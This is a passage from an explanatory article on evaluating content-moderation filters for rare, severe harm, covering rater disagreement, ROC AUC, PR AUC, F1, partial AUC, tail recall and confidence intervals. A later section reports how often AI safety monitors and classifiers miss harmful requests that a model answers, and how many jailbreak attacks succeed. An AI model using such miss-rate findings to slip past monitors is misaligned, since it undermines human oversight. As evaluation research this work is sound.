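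*DisaBench* (2026) tests how language models treat disability. Two raters judged each of 525 pairs of a prompt and a model's response, and they disagreed on 143. A further rater then labelled 57 of those disputed pairs as harmful, while the original raters had agreed that about 67 others were harmful. Some developers drop disputed items to get cleaner labels. Here, that would have raised agreement to 100% but discarded nearly half of the harmful pairs.

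*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of data labelling, argues that high kappa scores require a team to remove dissenting raters or labels. This claim is too strong, since better instructions can also raise kappa. But a team could easily raise it by dismissing a dissenting rater, even if that rater is the only one who understands the slang.

### Do clearer categories and expert raters help?

Most of this evidence concerns toxicity and hate speech. When the law defines a severe category, such as child sexual abuse material, a service can train specialists to apply that definition. In Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021), Gordon warns that precise definitions may lead raters to suppress their real views to give the "right" answer. For a legal category, however, the service wants raters to apply the definition even when their own views differ.

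Some evidence suggests that raters agree more about extreme content. Tonneau and colleagues report that raters in their data agreed most about the most extreme hate speech. Across eight languages, kappa averaged 0.47 for sorting tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral, and 0.67 for separating violent from non-violent hate. In *DisaBench*, raters agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping, while kappa was only 0.09 on pity.

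These comparisons are encouraging but limited. Kappas for classes of different prevalence aren't directly comparable, and kappa for violent hate fell to 0.49 in English-language samples from India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. Raters also made the violent/non-violent judgement only on tweets that already had a hate label, so their agreement doesn't show whether they would have found the violent tweets among all tweets, of which violent hate made up 0.025%.

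The evidence on expert raters is mixed. *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.58 among experts and 0.36 among crowd workers on whether language inappropriately targets someone. The crowd's majority vote agreed with the expert labels more than the crowd workers agreed with one another, so strong agreement between the two sets of labels can hide how unreliable individual crowd workers are. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which amateurs were more likely than experts to wrongly label posts as hate speech. When a class is rare, such mistakes can make up a large share of its positive labels in the test set.

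In other studies, experts had no clear advantage. Schouten and colleagues used experts for English and Dutch and students for four other languages. Kappa on toxicity was 0.35 and 0.32 for the experts and ranged from 0.32 to 0.60 for the students, though the languages differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expertise. Agreement among experts can also vary by category. In *MetaHarm* (2025), trained experts labelling YouTube videos agreed 87% of the time on addictive harms, such as gambling, but only 59% on hate and harassment.

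Raters can disagree even when the stakes are high. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) gave three psychiatrists a 90-minute training session and then had them rate 360 chatbot replies. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings came from differences between the replies, and the rest came from the raters and from measurement error. Disagreement was among the highest on replies that risked supporting suicide or self-harm, and lowest on replies about ADHD.

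In interviews, the psychiatrists gave coherent reasons for their ratings. One looked first for direct harm, another asked whether the reply would encourage the person to seek help, and the third wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. On the scale for how well a reply stated the chatbot's limits, the third psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5.

Experts may well agree more on whether a message expresses an intention to die than on how well a chatbot responds to a suicidal person, because the second question is more open. Legal definitions should narrow the disagreement further, but raters must still interpret coded phrases and judge whether the writer of a threat is serious. None of these studies measured agreement on child sexual abuse material or credible threats to life. A developer who relies on expert labels for those categories would need to have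 two specialists label the same sample independently, and report how many of each specialist's severe flags the other also made.

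## What do ROC AUC, PR AUC and F1 leave out when harm is rare?

Even if raters have labelled every item correctly, a developer still has to reduce a filter's scores to one number, usually ROC AUC, PR AUC or F1. All three pool severe items with mild ones, which is how Filter A came out ahead of Filter B earlier. They differ in which thresholds they cover and how heavily they count false alarms, and these differences can decide which filter looks better when harmful items are rare.

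### ROC AUC covers every false-positive rate

To draw a ROC curve, a developer lowers the threshold step by step and plots recall against the false-positive rate. The curve starts at (0, 0), where the filter flags nothing, and ends at (1, 1), where it flags everything. ROC AUC, the area under this curve, equals both the ranking probability described earlier and the filter's average recall over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%, weighted equally.

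Most of that range is useless to a large service. With a million harmless messages a day, a false-positive rate of 30% means 300,000 false alarms a day. Yet rates above 30% make up 70% of the range that ROC AUC averages over.

Take two invented filters, P and Q, whose curves each consist of two straight segments that meet at a corner.

| | Filter P | Filter Q |
|---|---|---|
| Corner (false-positive rate, recall) | (0.01, 0.80) | (0.10, 0.95) |
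| ROC AUC | 0.895 | 0.925 |
| Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | 80% | 9.5% |
| Recall at a 10% false-positive rate | 81.8% | 95% |

The area under an ROC curve with one corner is (1 + recall − false-positive rate)/2, using the values at the corner. The area is (1 + 0.80 − 0.01)/2 = 0.895 for P and (1 + 0.95 − 0.10)/2 = 0.925 for Q. Q has the larger area, but its recall rises evenly from 0 to 95% as the false-positive rate goes from 0 to 10%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Q's recall is only 9.5%, compared with 80% for P.

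P catches more harm than Q until the curves cross at a false-positive rate of about 8.6%, after which Q catches more. Q's lead is much smaller than P's lead at 1%, but it extends over more than 90% of the range of false-positive rates. If a service receives a million messages, 1,000 of them harmful, P catches 800 of the harmful messages with about 10,000 false alarms. Q catches 95 with the same number of false alarms, and needs about 84,000 to catch 800.

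P and Q are extreme examples, but curves often cross. Hand (2009) points out in *Measuring classifier performance* that developers mostly compare similar classifiers, so one curve seldom lies above the other everywhere. He cites an earlier comparison in which only one of ten datasets had a single classifier that was best throughout.

ROC AUC also doesn't reflect the threshold that a service uses. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial filter, Tuteliq Detect, on 2,332 AI-written cases of fraud, bullying and other harms, along with harmless lookalikes. On English messages about gambling harm, its ROC AUC was 1.000, so every harmful case scored above every harmless one. But the filter recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful cases. These misses came from the rule that turns scores into actions, so a better rule would fix them without retraining.

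Like pairwise agreement, ROC AUC lets developers compare filters before anyone has chosen a threshold. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) gives this as the reason for its popularity. If one filter's ROC curve lies above another's throughout, that filter catches at least as large a share of harmful items at every false-positive rate and has a larger AUC. ROC AUC also stays the same when only the proportion of harmful items changes, so developers can use it to compare results from test sets with different proportions, provided the items themselves are similar.

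### Precision and F1 change with prevalence

The effect of prevalence on precision, seen earlier in the batch of 10,000 messages, follows this formula:

precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

The table applies this formula to a filter with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

| Prevalence of harmful items | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
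| 50% | 98.9% | 0.94 |
| 10% | 90.9% | 0.90 |
| 1% | 47.6% | 0.62 |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 0.15 |

The filter is equally good at telling harmful items from harmless ones in every row. The same filter can therefore have an F1 of 0.94 on a balanced test set and 0.15 on realistic traffic. Balanced sets also inflate the F1 of poor filters. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.67 when half the items are harmful, but only 0.002 when one in 1,000 is.

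Tuzhykov recalculated the commercial filter's precision for lower rates of harm. The table shows the English results. About half the cases in each category were harmful, and the last column gives a cautious lower estimate of precision if only 1% were.

| Category | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision on the test set | Cautious precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | 84.9% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 19.5% |
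| Money-mule recruitment | 94.1% | 1.7% | 98.2% | 12.8% |
| Social engineering | 92.5% | 4.3% | 95.7% | 8.3% |
| Romance scams | 85.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 20.0% |
| Gambling harm | 85.6% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 20.0% |
| Bullying | 89.1% | 1.7% | 98.1% | 11.9% |

The cautious figures combine the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for recall with the upper end of the interval for the false-positive rate. With the observed rates, precision at 1% prevalence is 18% to 36% in the three categories that had any false alarms.

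In each of the other three categories, the filter flagged none of the 115 to 118 harmless cases, but samples of that size can't rule out a false-positive rate as high as 3.2%. At 1% prevalence, precision could therefore be anywhere from about 20% to 100%. A developer would need about 3,800 harmless cases with no false positives to lower that upper bound to 0.1%. A balanced test set makes this problem worse because half of its items are harmful, while precision on real traffic depends mostly on how often the filter flags harmless content.

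These figures may be too pessimistic for ordinary traffic, because Tuzhykov chose harmless cases that closely resembled harmful ones. But restating precision also assumes that recall will be as high in use as it was in the test. Across all languages, the filter caught 95.1% of messages written by perpetrators but only 63.6% of bystanders' reports of ongoing harm, which were sent without the settings the service offers for such reports. Recall was above 89% on text from the two AI models that wrote most of the test, but 67.9% on a small sample from a third. A company engaged by the filter's vendor commissioned the study, though the vendor had no editorial control.

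Low prevalence isn't the only problem with F1. Written in terms of counts,

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

In F1, a missed item and a false alarm add the same amount to the denominator, so a missed threat to life counts as much as a wrongly flagged joke. Each extra flag adds 1 to the denominator, and adds 2 to the numerator if the item is harmful. On average, flagging an item therefore raises F1 only if its probability of being harmful is more than half the current F1. If a filter's F1 is 0.62, flagging items with less than a 31% chance of being harmful would lower it, although a service might want to review a message with a 5% chance of being a credible threat.

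A filter for Taiwanese users shows how this can affect a comparison. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) fine-tuned one model on three versions of their training data and tested the resulting models on 665 prompts, 133 of them harmful. The counts below follow from the rates they report.

| Training data | Harmful prompts missed | False alarms | F1 | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mix, 7% harmful | 8 | 1 | 0.965 | 0.970 |
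| Balanced, with AI-written examples | 5 | 5 | 0.962 | 0.950 |
| Balanced, without AI-written examples | 3 | 9 | 0.956 | 0.952 |

The version with the highest F1 missed more harmful prompts than the other two. It missed five more than the last version but raised eight fewer false alarms, so the last version is better at these thresholds if a miss does more than 1.6 times as much harm as a false alarm. The version with the highest F1 also has the highest PR AUC, although the other two are almost level. With 133 harmful prompts, differences of a few misses could be due to chance.

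Harmful prompts made up 20% of this test set but only 7.18% of the researchers' full data pool. If each version kept its recall and false-positive rate at the lower prevalence, the first version's F1 lead over the last would grow from about 0.01 to 0.07. Chu and colleagues have a reasonable case for their choice, because in their experience of running such filters, false alarms annoy users and raise maintenance costs, but a service screening for threats to life might choose differently.

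F1 is a fair summary when misses and false alarms matter about equally and all filters are tested on the same data, each at the threshold it will use. Harmful content should also be about as common in the test set as in real traffic.

### PR AUC gives the most weight to the highest scores

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls, and PR AUC is the area under it. You can compute nearly the same number more simply by setting the threshold at each harmful item's score in turn and averaging the precision at those thresholds.

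*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) explains that a filter that scores at random gets a PR AUC equal to the prevalence of harmful items. A PR AUC of 0.10 is therefore very poor on a balanced set, but 100 times the chance level when one item in 1,000 is harmful.

Many researchers recommend precision-recall curves for rare classes because they reflect the number of false alarms. In one of Saito and Rehmsmeier's simulations, a classifier finds 500 of 1,000 positives (the class it is looking for) at a false-positive rate of 16%. With 1,000 negatives, that means 160 false alarms and a precision of about 75%. Increasing the negatives to 10,000 raises the false alarms to 1,600 and lowers precision to about 25%, but leaves the ROC curve unchanged.

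PR AUC can also reverse a ranking based on ROC AUC. In *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, Davis and Goadrich (2006) constructed two crossing curves for a dataset with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. The first curve represents a ranking with more than half of the positives near the top. It had a lower ROC AUC than the second (0.813 against 0.875) but a far higher PR AUC (0.514 against 0.038). The order of filters P and Q also reverses, with a PR AUC of about 0.060 for P and 0.009 for Q at 0.1% prevalence.

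Saito and Rehmsmeier found such a reversal in real data. They tested programs that search a worm's genome for the genes of small regulatory molecules, using 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates. The program with the best ROC AUC, 0.886, had a PR AUC of 0.054. Another had a lower ROC AUC, 0.772, but a higher PR AUC, 0.106.

These reversals can happen only when the curves cross. Davis and Goadrich proved that one ROC curve never falls below another if and only if the same is true of their precision-recall curves. They also warn against joining distant points on a precision-recall curve with straight lines, because precision doesn't change linearly between them. In one of their examples, doing so gives a PR AUC of 0.50 instead of 0.031.

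McDermott, Zhang and colleagues dispute the common claim that PR AUC is the better metric whenever positives are rare (*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, 2024). They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the claim, 167 of them without a source. Papers cited Davis and Goadrich for the claim 144 times, but Davis and Goadrich recommended precision-recall curves for rare classes and never said that the area under them was the better measure.

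Their first theorem puts the two metrics in matching form. Set the threshold at the score of each harmful item in turn, as before. Then

ROC AUC = 1 − average of (false-positive rate)

PR AUC = 1 − average of (share of harmless items × false-positive rate / share of all items flagged)

The second expression divides the false-positive rate by the share of items flagged. That share is small when the threshold is high, so false positives near the top of the ranking count for more.

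Their second theorem concerns the smallest possible improvement to a ranking, which is to swap a harmful item with the harmless item just above it. Any such swap raises ROC AUC by the same amount. According to the theorem, it raises PR AUC more when the two items have higher scores. The increase is

(precision at the harmful item before the swap / number of items above it) / number of harmful items

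Suppose a test set has 100 harmful items. If the top-scoring item is harmless and the second is harmful, swapping them raises precision at the harmful item from 1/2 to 1. If the lowest-scoring harmful item is in 10,001st place, moving it up one place raises precision at that item from 100/10,001 to 100/10,000. The first swap adds about 500,000 times as much to PR AUC as the second.

The theorem is stated without exceptions, but the formula shows that it has some. If a filter ranks ten harmless items first, then ten harmful ones, then one harmless and one harmful, swapping the last two items adds more to PR AUC than swapping the tenth and eleventh, because precision is higher further down the list. In most filters precision falls as scores fall, so the theorem usually holds.

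P has a higher PR AUC than Q because it puts fewer harmless items near the top of its ranking. This is true even when harm isn't rare: on a balanced test set, P's PR AUC is about 0.92 and Q's is about 0.89.

### What this means for severe items with low scores

The weighting matters if a filter gives severe content low scores, as it might with coded grooming messages. Suppose a service receives the million items from the earlier example, with 10,000 mild items and 100 severe ones, and flags the 20,000 with the highest scores. The flagged items are all the mild ones, mixed evenly with 10,000 harmless ones. The severe items rank around the middle of the remaining 980,000. The developer can either move the mild items above the harmless ones in the flagged group, or raise the scores of the severe items so that the filter flags them too.

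| | ROC AUC | PR AUC | Severe items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 0.990 | 0.495 | 0 |
| Better sorting of the flagged items | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0 |
| Severe items moved into the flagged group | 0.995 | 0.502 | 100 |

PR AUC doubles when the filter sorts items better, even though it catches no more severe items. PR AUC hardly changes when the filter instead catches all 100 severe items. ROC AUC rises equally in both cases. Better sorting is useful because the service could raise its threshold and spare reviewers 10,000 false alarms, but a developer who selected filters by PR AUC would be choosing shorter review queues over catching severe content.

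McDermott and colleagues also prove that PR AUC can favor improvements in groups where harm is more common. Suppose harmful items are much rarer in private chats than in public comments, and the filter is calibrated for private chats (for example, 20% of chats scored 0.2 are harmful). As harm in private chats becomes rarer, it becomes almost certain that the swap with the largest effect on PR AUC is between two public comments. A developer who tuned the filter for PR AUC would then mostly improve it on public comments, which would be a poor outcome if grooming took place mainly in private chats.

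Their simulations support the theorem, but the samples were tiny. Each group had only 100 items, of which 5% were harmful in one group and 1% in the other, so the second group contained about one harmful item. In the more realistic version, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the ranking slightly and kept the best of 15 attempts. Selecting by PR AUC raised ROC AUC for the group with more harm and lowered it for the other, while selecting by ROC AUC raised it for both.

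The evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained models on four datasets, including hospital and criminal-justice records, and compared groups by sex and race. Results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence, but PR AUC favoured the higher-prevalence group more strongly as the difference in prevalence grew, with a rank correlation of 0.905 across the eight comparisons. None of the datasets concerned content moderation.

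They recommend ROC AUC when misses are very harmful, as in cancer screening, because a clinic would set a low threshold and errors among low-scoring patients would then matter most. This advice suits a service only if it can handle the number of items a low threshold flags. Missing severe content is also harmful, but limited review capacity often keeps the threshold high. A service operating at a false-positive rate of 1% would choose Q over P if it relied on ROC AUC. The errors that matter most to such a service are close to its threshold, but ROC AUC gives them no special weight, and PR AUC gives more weight to errors at higher scores.

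PR AUC suits a service whose reviewers start with the highest-scoring items and stop when time runs out, provided that missing one harmful item is about as bad as missing another. McDermott and colleagues recommend it for similar work, such as choosing a few promising molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

### Does ROC AUC apply the same costs to every filter?

Hand raised a deeper objection, that ROC AUC measures different filters by different standards. For any view of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, some threshold minimises the total harm from a filter's errors. Hand showed that ROC AUC is a rescaled average of this minimum harm over many such views, and that the weight on each view depends on the filter's own scores.

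For example, at 1% prevalence, filter P's curve divides the items into two groups. The high-scoring group contains about 2% of all items and has 1.2 harmless items for every harmful one, so flagging it breaks even if a miss does 1.2 times the harm of a false alarm. The low-scoring group contains the other 98% and has 490 harmless items for every harmful one, so flagging it breaks even if a miss does 490 times the harm of a false alarm. Hand's formula weights each of these break-even ratios by its group's share of the items.

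| | Harm of a miss relative to a false alarm | Weight in ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Filter P, high-scoring group | 1.2 | 2% |
| Filter P, low-scoring group | 490 | 98% |
| Filter Q, high-scoring group | 10 | 11% |
| Filter Q, low-scoring group | 1,782 | 89% |

ROC AUC thus weights a miss mostly as if it were 490 times as bad as a false alarm for P and 1,782 times as bad for Q, even though a missed threat does the same harm whichever filter misses it.

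Hand proposed the H measure, which applies one set of weights to every filter. He advised researchers to choose weights that suit their problem and offered a default for when they can't. The default treats misses and false alarms symmetrically and puts only 0.03% of its weight on cases where a miss is at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so it would be a poor choice for severe content.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the inconsistency comes from assuming that the user always picks the best threshold. The best threshold on one dataset may not be the best on the next. They instead set the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen test item and treat all cost weights between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The expected loss then falls linearly as ROC AUC rises, and the weights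 are the same for every filter. Neither side disputed the interpretation of ROC AUC as the probability of ranking a random pair correctly, since it doesn't involve costs.

The reply is mathematically sound, but it sets the threshold at a random item's score, which is a strange way to run a filter. Such a threshold is as likely to flag more than half of all traffic as less than half, and it flags less than 1% only one time in 100. At 1% prevalence, the expected loss in Flach and colleagues' formula is 0.49 for a perfect ranking and 0.51 for a completely reversed one, because badly placed thresholds cause nearly all the loss. A service that knows roughly how many false alarms it can handle has no reason to average over such thresholds.

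Later work from both sides leaves room for agreement. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* limits the charge of incoherence to decisions that depend only on an item's own score and a threshold. The charge therefore doesn't cover a service that reviews the 500 highest-scoring items each day, because whether it reviews an item also depends on the other items' scores. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) advise developers to choose thresholds by a method that suits what they know about the conditions of use, and then to compare the expected losses.

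*Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* notes that choosing a classifier by any single number can give the wrong one for particular conditions, and suggests keeping several classifiers. A service could run P while it can accept a false-positive rate of only 1%, and switch to Q if it hires enough reviewers to handle 10%. Between those rates, it could send a random share of items to each filter. The combined curve has a ROC AUC of 0.960, higher than either filter alone. But if the service knows that 1% is its limit, it only needs to compare recall at that rate, which is 80% for P and 9.5% for Q.

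## Which metrics measure performance on rare, severe content?

Recall at an acceptable false-positive rate still counts threats to life and insults together. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Filter A had a recall of about 90% but missed half of the severe items. A service therefore needs two kinds of tail metric. The first measures performance only at thresholds that raise acceptably few false alarms, and the second measures it only on the most severe items, or on the category or group that the filter serves worst.

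### Recall where false alarms are affordable

To measure recall at a fixed false-positive rate α, a developer finds the threshold that a share α of the harmless items exceed, and then counts the harmful items above it:

recall at α = (harmful items scoring above the threshold) / (all harmful items)

The size of the review team usually decides what α can be. If a service receives N items a day and its reviewers can handle K of them, the flags have to satisfy

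N × [prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate] ≤ K

Suppose a service receives a million messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and 20 reviewers can check 250 each, or 5,000 in total. If they check every message the filter flags, its false-positive rate can't exceed about 0.5%. Filter P from the previous section would reach the reviewers' limit at a false-positive rate of 0.46%, where its recall is only 37%. At a 1% false-positive rate, its recall is 80%, but reviewers would have to check 10,790 messages a day, which would take 44 people.

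A developer can also measure recall within the budget directly, by sorting a day's items by score and counting the harmful ones among the top K. This measure accounts for the time reviewers spend on correct flags. Filters A and B both flagged 9,899 harmless items, but A sent reviewers 18,949 items in total and B sent 17,994, because A flagged more insults. To fit the same budget as B, A would need a higher threshold. But recall within a budget changes with traffic and prevalence, so a figure from one service is a poor guide to another. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is easier to compare across services.

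Partial AUC covers a range of rates instead of one. It is the area under the ROC curve between false-positive rates of 0 and α. A perfect filter gets α and a random one gets α²/2, so the raw numbers are tiny and hard to read. Dividing by α turns them into the average recall over the range. Donna McClish, a biostatistician, proposed a different rescaling in 1989, which gives 0.5 to a random filter and 1 to a perfect one:

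standardised partial AUC = ½ × [1 + (partial AUC − α²/2) / (α − α²/2)]

With α at 1%, Filter P has a partial AUC of 0.004, an average recall of 40% and a standardised score of 0.70. Filter Q has the higher ROC AUC, but its standardised score is 0.52, barely better than chance in this range. The standardised score can make a filter seem better than it is, since 0.70 sounds better than catching 40% of the harm.

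*LeakBoost* (2026), a paper on privacy attacks, reports both partial AUC and recall at a fixed low false-positive rate, and argues that partial AUC is more stable. That is a good reason to use it while the exact threshold is undecided. A service that already knows its false-positive limit should still look at recall at that limit, because partial AUC also counts performance at stricter thresholds that the service won't use.

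### Precedents in privacy and drug discovery

Research on membership inference, where an attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data, has a well-developed argument for ignoring performance at high false-positive rates. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time on every user. Both are 50.05% accurate overall, but only the first reliably exposes anyone.

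Carlini and colleagues found a similar gap in a real attack, which had an accuracy of 60% on a balanced set but identified no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They recommend reporting recall at false-positive rates such as 0.1% or 0.001%, along with the whole ROC curve on a logarithmic scale, which makes the low rates visible.

Drug researchers have a budget problem much like a review team's. A computer ranks a large library of molecules, and the laboratory can afford to test only those near the top. A standard measure is the enrichment factor:

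enrichment factor = (share of active molecules found in the top x%) / x%

The enrichment factor is recall within a fixed top portion of a ranked list, divided by that portion's share of the list. If the top 1% of the list contains 20% of the active molecules, the enrichment factor is 20. Truchon and Bayly's BEDROC score, from 2007, replaces the sharp cutoff with weights that shrink exponentially down the list. At a common setting, the top 8% of the list accounts for about 80% of the weight.

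Neither precedent fully applies to content filters, because misses matter little in both fields. An attacker may be satisfied with a few victims identified with certainty, and a chemist with a few promising molecules. Finding 5% of members with almost no false alarms would make an attack alarming, but a filter that found 5% of death threats would be nearly useless. A service can adopt the limit on false alarms, but it must also require high recall within that limit. BEDROC also shares PR AUC's weakness on severe content that receives low scores.

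### Recall on the worst items and groups

Severe recall covers only severe content, but it can still be high when recall is low in one category, such as the coded grooming in the earlier example. Worst-category recall, the lowest recall of any category, shows this weakness.

Lu and colleagues show how far this figure can diverge from an average. Their filter finds similar past posts in a library of 40,000 and classifies each new post by a vote among their labels. The researchers kept the library's size fixed but increased the most common label's frequency from equal to the rarest label's to eight times as high. Average F1 over the labels fell from 83.8% to 69.3%. Recall on the worst label fell much more, from 76.6% to 51.4%, even though the F1 average gives every label the same weight.

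The label with the lowest recall may be one of the less serious ones. In the main comparison, this filter's recall was lowest on low-risk posts, at 76.0%, and highest on high-risk posts, at 90.1%. A service that cares about severe content should take the minimum recall over its severe categories only. Otherwise, a developer might spend months improving the detection of mild content.

The same calculation can be done separately for each group of victims. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) discusses the figures OpenAI published for its new classifier of child sexual abuse images. The classifier's main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black and between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. If the test images resemble real ones, the classifier is more likely to miss abuse of Black children.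 Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for disclosing this gap and point out that nobody can tell whether rival classifiers do better, because their developers don't publish such figures.

None of these metrics means much without a limit on false alarms. A filter that flags everything has a recall of 100% on severe content, on every category and on every group. The solution is to set the threshold on harmless items first and to count severe items afterwards:

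severe recall at α = (severe items scoring above the threshold for α) / (all severe items)

By this measure, Filter B comes out well ahead of Filter A.

If a service runs a separate classifier for each category, α has to cover all of them together. Ten classifiers that each flag 1% of harmless items could together flag up to 10%. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a single filter that outputs a policy category with each verdict, so a team can count misses and false alarms by category.

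### What recent papers and safeguard reports measure

Some developers now set filters to the same false-positive rate before comparing them. They often estimate that rate from the share of ordinary conversations a filter refuses, since nearly all such conversations are harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), on filters for Anthropic's Claude models, reports that the filters raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations. In one comparison, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) sets each classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then compares how many attacks succeed.

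Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, combines both kinds of tail metric. Seven monitors screened harmful requests to an AI model, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts. Karne then computed recall separately on the requests that the model answered, on the grounds that a miss does no harm if the model refuses anyway. The table shows the hardest of three versions of the test, in which the model answered 340 of 647 requests. (The two probes and Latent Guard read the model's internal activity, and the others read only the text.)

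| Monitor | ROC AUC | Recall on all requests | Recall on answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 54% | 47% |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 45% | 22% |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 43% | 21% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 59% | 55% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 40% | 26% |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 44% | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 15% | 4% |

The monitor with the fourth-highest ROC AUC has the highest recall at the 1% rate. Despite its ROC AUC of 0.92, the attention probe misses almost four in five of the requests that matter most. Those requests vary with the model behind the monitor, although Karne found the same pattern with a second model.

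Comparing monitors at the same false-alarm rate also shows how much of a gain comes only from flagging more harmless prompts. Of 344 requests that the model answered in some versions but not others, the best single monitor missed 153. Adding a second monitor cut the misses to 108, but the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. The best monitor alone missed 116 when it was also allowed to flag 1.8%. So 37 of the 45 additional catches came from the higher false-alarm rate, and only eight from the second monitor.

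Other developers compare filters that find about the same amount of harm and count the false alarms. *Exstill* (2026) compares its makers' guard model with Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, which detects harm about equally well. The makers' model flagged 9.8% of a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, less than half Qwen3Guard's rate. Those prompts are deliberately difficult, so neither rate predicts false alarms on ordinary traffic. OpenAI estimated that its new child-abuse classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). That would nearly halve the reviewers' work, but a service wouldn't catch more abuse unless it used the time saved to lower the threshold for flagging images.

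OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) shows how much a safety metric depends on its denominator. OpenAI tested the model's standard mode and its slower "thinking" mode with prompts designed to produce forbidden images, and an automated grader judged the results.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
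| Rule-breaking images caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Images harmless or caught | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The filters missed 12.5% of the rule-breaking images in thinking mode, more than three times the share in standard mode. The two modes still look equally safe in the last row because the model produces far fewer forbidden images in thinking mode. Recall is the better guide to how well the filters work and to what would happen if someone found a way to make the model produce more forbidden images, although the last row better reflects what these prompts would show a user.

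The card for the next version, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, breaks results down by policy category. It gives the share of test prompts that the safeguards blocked and the share that ended with an unsafe image on screen. For one of the two new models, blocked prompts made up about 95% of the two groups combined. This is a rough estimate of recall, because some blocked prompts might have produced a harmless image. The figure was 99% for sexual content but 78% for "nonviolent and violent wrongdoing", the worst category.

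Neither card gives a false-positive rate, so readers can't tell a better filter from a stricter threshold.

### How much can a small test show?

Severe examples are scarce, and recall computed on a few of them is noisy. The Wilson interval is a common way to show this. If a filter catches a share p of n severe items, the 95% interval runs between

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

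where z is 1.96.

| Severe items caught | Measured recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 95% | 76% to 99% |
| 95 of 100 | 95% | 89% to 98% |
| 950 of 1,000 | 95% | 93% to 96% |

With 20 severe examples, it is hard to tell a filter that misses one in four from one that misses almost none. Suppose a regulator requires 95% recall. A filter whose true recall is 90% would pass a 20-item test 39% of the time, but a 100-item test only 6% of the time. It is safer to require the lower end of the confidence interval to meet the target. For example, a filter could show a recall of at least 90% by this standard if it caught 133 of 140 items.

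The interval also assumes the items are independent. OpenAI re-ran the same prompts in thinking mode because the first run produced too few forbidden images to measure recall. The formula gives an interval of 84% to 90% for the resulting 406 catches out of 464. But repeated prompts tend to produce similar images, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Breaking results down by category makes the samples even smaller. The 78% for wrongdoing appears to rest on 25 blocked prompts and 7 unsafe images, which gives a confidence interval of 61% to 89%. For extremism, the same model showed no unsafe images, but the published percentages would fit a sample of 39 prompts. Zero out of 39 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

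Worst-category recall also tends to be too low, because it is the minimum of several noisy estimates. If a filter has a true recall of 95% in each of ten categories and is tested on 20 items per category, at least one category will show recall of 85% or lower by chance more than half the time. A developer who retrained the filter to fix that category would often be responding to random variation. Developers would do better to publish the count and interval for every category and collect more examples where recall looks weak.

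Estimates of the false-alarm rate are noisy too. If a threshold flags 0.1% of 10,000 harmless prompts, that estimate is based on only ten flagged prompts, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Harmless prompts are easy to collect, though, so developers can more easily reduce this uncertainty by testing a larger sample.

These are good reasons to collect more severe examples and publish intervals, but not to go back to an average over the whole test set, which is precise because it mostly measures performance on other content.

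### Can one figure serve every platform?

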